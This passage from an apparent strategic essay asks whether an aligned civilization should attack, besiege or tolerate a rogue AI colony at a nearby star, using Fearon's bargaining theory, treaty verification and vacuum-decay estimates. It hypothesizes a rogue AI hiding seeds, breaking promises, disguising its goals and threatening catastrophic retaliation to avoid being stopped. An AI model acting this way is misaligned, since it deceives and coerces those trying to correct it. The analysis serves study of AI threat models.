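In year 50, $F$ depends on what else the aligned side has done. If it sent ships to every star in year 30, a probe that leaves the colony after year 50 can't reach any star before they do, so destroying the colony in year 50 saves few stars. Bombardment in year 41 could save more, because by then the colony could have launched only about four one-tonne seeds with fusion brakes, compared with about 2,000 by year 50. But if the aligned side has sent no settlers, a successful attack in year 50 could save a large part of the galaxy.

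The attack in year 320 fails because the attackers have too little power. A coalition that could supply 20 stars' output for 1,000 years would use only four millionths of the energy the captured star would eventually provide, so patient attackers could accept very poor odds. But a single home system doesn't have that much power, and increasing $H$ doesn't help when $P$ is close to zero. A colony that doubles every six months would have a full swarm by year 49, so it would be almost as hard to defeat in year 50 as in year 320.

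### Fighting to end suffering

Millidge's exception for a young defender applies in the standard case unless the colony grows very quickly. In the late case, only the other exception is left, and it fits an aligned civilization awkwardly. Such a civilization may not want the rogue AI destroyed for its own sake, but it may care about harm that a count of captured resources leaves out.

*Anders Sandberg on war in space* describes a hypothetical civilization devoted to reducing suffering. It would have a reason to take resources from a neighbour that caused suffering, even if the neighbour claimed to do more good than harm. If the pursuers think the colony's use of its system is ten times as bad as their own would be good, then, ignoring $F$, they should accept 11 times the cost they would accept for the system alone. They could also gain $H$ without $S$ by destroying the colony's computers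 and leaving the system unoccupied. This would end the suffering there, at least until the colony rebuilt.

Attackers who wanted to end suffering in the colony would have trouble knowing whether there was any. Waste heat shows roughly how much energy the colony uses, but not whether its computers run minds that suffer. Wiblin suggests that an attacker who wants to stop something specific might achieve it through negotiation or trade, using far fewer resources than an attack.

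### Why rational enemies might still fight

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why rational states ever fight, given that both could save the cost of war by agreeing on its likely result beforehand. If side A would win with probability $p$, and war would cost the two sides $c_A$ and $c_B$ as shares of what they are fighting over, both prefer any deal that gives A a share between

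$$p - c_A \quad\text{and}\quad p + c_B$$

If the pursuers have a 60 percent chance of winning and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by fighting, both should prefer any deal that gives the pursuers between 50 and 70 percent of the prize.

One obstacle is private information that each side has reasons to hide or distort. Suppose the pursuers think they have an 80 percent chance of winning, and the rogue AI puts the pursuers' chance at 30 percent. The pursuers want at least 70 percent of the prize, but the rogue AI will give up at most 40. Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan couldn't correct the Russians' mistake by explaining its plan, because that would have made the plan less likely to work. The rogue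 AI would have the same problem with its hidden seeds, because it couldn't prove where they are without exposing them to attack.

Launching a fleet takes a lot of resources, which makes it more convincing than words. In the standard case, the colony sees the launch in year 40. If it offers terms immediately, the offer reaches the fleet in year 43 but doesn't reach home until year 50, so the fleet would need authority to negotiate.

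Promises that one side will later want to break are a bigger obstacle for a growing colony. In Fearon's model of preventive war, the rising side's chance of winning increases from $p_1$ to $p_2$ after one period. The declining side would pay a cost $c$ to fight, measured in periods of full control of the prize, and values each period at a fraction $\delta$ of the one before. It does better to attack immediately if

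$$\delta p_2 - p_1 > c\,(1-\delta)^2$$

Suppose the colony's chance rises from 5 to 95 percent, $\delta$ is 0.9 and $c$ is 0.4. The left side is about 0.8 and the right side is 0.004, so the pursuers attack, even if they never expect the colony to attack them. They fear the terms they would have to accept once it was strong. The rogue AI could offer them the whole system for now, but it couldn't guarantee it would keep its word later.

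Fearon notes that a rising power can sometimes avoid war by giving up part of what makes it stronger. For example, the colony could let the pursuers' machines control half its collectors. This problem also fades after saturation, when the colony's power at its own star stops growing. So promises would be easier to believe in year 320 than in year 50, although the pursuers would have much less to bargain with.

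A large advantage from striking first can also make promises of peace worthless. If the pursuers have an 80 percent chance of winning when they attack first and a 30 percent chance when they are attacked first, the gap is 50 points. In Fearon's model, no peace can hold if that gap exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war, which are 20 points in the earlier example. Beams that arrive without warning widen the gap, while hidden seeds and scattered weapons narrow it by letting the colony survive a first strike. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage alone causes many wars, because the European powers had lived in peace with the same weapons before July 1914.

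The last obstacle to a deal is a prize that can't be divided. Fearon finds this less convincing because states can usually pay each other, link several disputes or take turns. Powell (2006) goes further and treats apparent indivisibility as another problem of keeping promises. The two sides could easily divide the stars around the colony, or even the light of its own star. Pursuers who want to end suffering could also accept a partial reduction if they couldn't get more.

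But some rogue AIs would have little interest in a deal. Carlsmith argues that a paperclip maximiser would agree to avoid pointless waste because it wants to use resources for something, whereas what he calls locusts would enjoy an arms race. The pursuers would need to know which kind they faced, and a locust would have good reason to pose as a paperclip maximiser.

### Checking a treaty from 10 light years away

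A border treaty might let the rogue AI keep its star and a few neighbours if it sent nothing beyond them. Home would find it very hard to check by telescope whether the AI was complying. Launching a one-tonne seed at 0.5c takes as much energy as a Sun-like star emits in about 40 nanoseconds, or 25 microseconds if the seed carries fusion brakes. A saturated colony could spread that energy use over months and point the launching beam away from home.

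If home did notice, it would see the launch 10 years late. A beam fired in reply would reach the colony 20 years after the launch, and a fleet at 0.5c would reach it after 30 years, when the seed would be 15 light years from the colony. The rogue AI would have just as much trouble checking the pursuers' promises, since a beam might be its first sign that they had broken the truce.

Inspectors inside the system could discover a violation within days. They would need their own power supply and weapons to stop it, which would amount to a partial occupation. If the colony overpowered them, the home side would find out ten years later, when their regular signals stopped arriving.

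The location of the border would matter as well. Fearon points out that giving up territory can make the other side stronger in the next dispute. Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union in 1939, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more. A neighbouring star could be worth much more than the energy it supplies, because whoever holds it can attack a swarm from another direction.

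Trade would be limited too. Sending goods at half the speed of light takes enormous energy, and two sides that already know how to build everything would have few designs to sell each other. The aligned side could offer to leave certain stars alone if the rogue AI stopped causing suffering, but it would need inspectors to check that it had, and the offer might encourage the rogue AI to threaten more harm later.

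### Threats the colony could make

The rogue AI could try to deter an attack by threatening to hit back. Millidge expects a second strike to be weaker than the first, because the attacker has had time to prepare for it, but thinks it could still inflict heavy losses. A saturated colony could easily threaten the home system's planets this way, but a colony that doubled every year could barely do so in year 50. One laser array 10,000 kilometres wide, even if it were as light as bare film, would weigh about 700 million tonnes, which is most of the colony's mass at that point.

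*MAD with Aliens* argues that only a civilization with reason to fear another's current or future power would have reason to destroy it, so differences in technology should not always rule out deterrence. But the pursuers would attack a young colony because of what it could become, while it still had little to retaliate with.

Threatening to ruin the system would be less effective. The colony could wreck its own swarm and fill the inner system with debris, but the star would keep shining, and a new swarm would need only a small part of the available material. If the pursuers came mainly to end the harm or stop the spread, carrying out the threat would partly achieve their goal.

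The most extreme threat is vacuum decay. If empty space is not in its lowest possible energy state, a bubble of lower-energy vacuum could form and expand at almost the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. In the comments on Carlsmith's talk, Greenblatt guessed there was about a 40 percent chance that agents in our universe could cause this. The guess is based on what Greenblatt had heard from well-informed people, and the comment includes no calculation.

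*The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (Stone, Saleh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of physicists that got 20 replies from the 105 experts identified. On average, respondents gave a 45.6 percent chance that the vacuum could decay and, if it could, an 18.8 percent chance that arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger the decay. Multiplying the averages gives about 9 percent. But the second average doesn't match the published breakdown, in which five people answered at least 90 percent, one answered 50 and one answered 10. Those answers alone would bring the average to at least 25.5 percent and the product to about 12 percent. The averages also hide a sharp disagreement, since eleven of the 20 said that triggering decay was impossible.

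*Destroying the universe* puts the chance that a galactic civilization could destroy the universe at around 25 percent, but rates this as very unlikely with one solar system's resources. A suitable vacuum-decay bubble would need less than a kilojoule, so energy is not the main obstacle. *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* (2023) finds that it would take about 1,000 Higgs bosons, the particles linked to the field that gives other particles mass, and that collisions between a few particles would almost never work. Preparing that many bosons in the right state may be impossible.

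On these estimates, a colony at one star could probably not carry out the threat. If it could, the bubble would reach home ten years later with almost no warning. A rogue AI about to lose everything might be willing to do it, but it couldn't prove that it was able to, because a test would destroy both sides. The possibility gives the pursuers a reason to attack before the rogue AI has a galaxy's resources and to leave it alone after that.

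### Attack, siege or toleration

The pursuers could also besiege the colony by bombarding it repeatedly without invading. Millidge thinks a determined attacker could do this indefinitely for a small but significant share of its energy. The earlier beam figures imply a similar share. A full swarm at home could sweep the inner part of the colony's system in about a week, so one sweep a year would take about 2 percent of the swarm's output. If each sweep destroyed at least half the machines, a colony that doubled every year would stop growing.

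The siege would have to last as long as the colony could rebuild, though, and it would not damage buried or distant machines, or collectors kept edge-on to the home star.

| Policy | Main costs in the standard case | Main costs in the late case |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | weeks of home's output, and a slight delay in settling other stars | more power than one home system has |
| Siege | about 2 percent of a full swarm's output, with beams arriving from year 48 | the same share of output, plus return fire from a saturated colony |
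| Toleration | one system, continuing harm and permanent defences nearby | perhaps 40,000 systems, continuing harm and a far longer border |

Tolerating the colony takes few resources only if the aligned side can contain it or the rogue AI keeps its promises. Otherwise the aligned side would have to keep sending help to neighbouring systems whose stars are too dim to power an adequate defence on their own.

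Delaying an attack also helps a growing colony more than a saturated one. If the pursuers tolerate a saturated colony for another decade, it gains hardly any more power from its own star to resist a later attack. If they tolerate a colony from year 50 to year 60 while it doubles every year, it will be a thousand times larger by the end.
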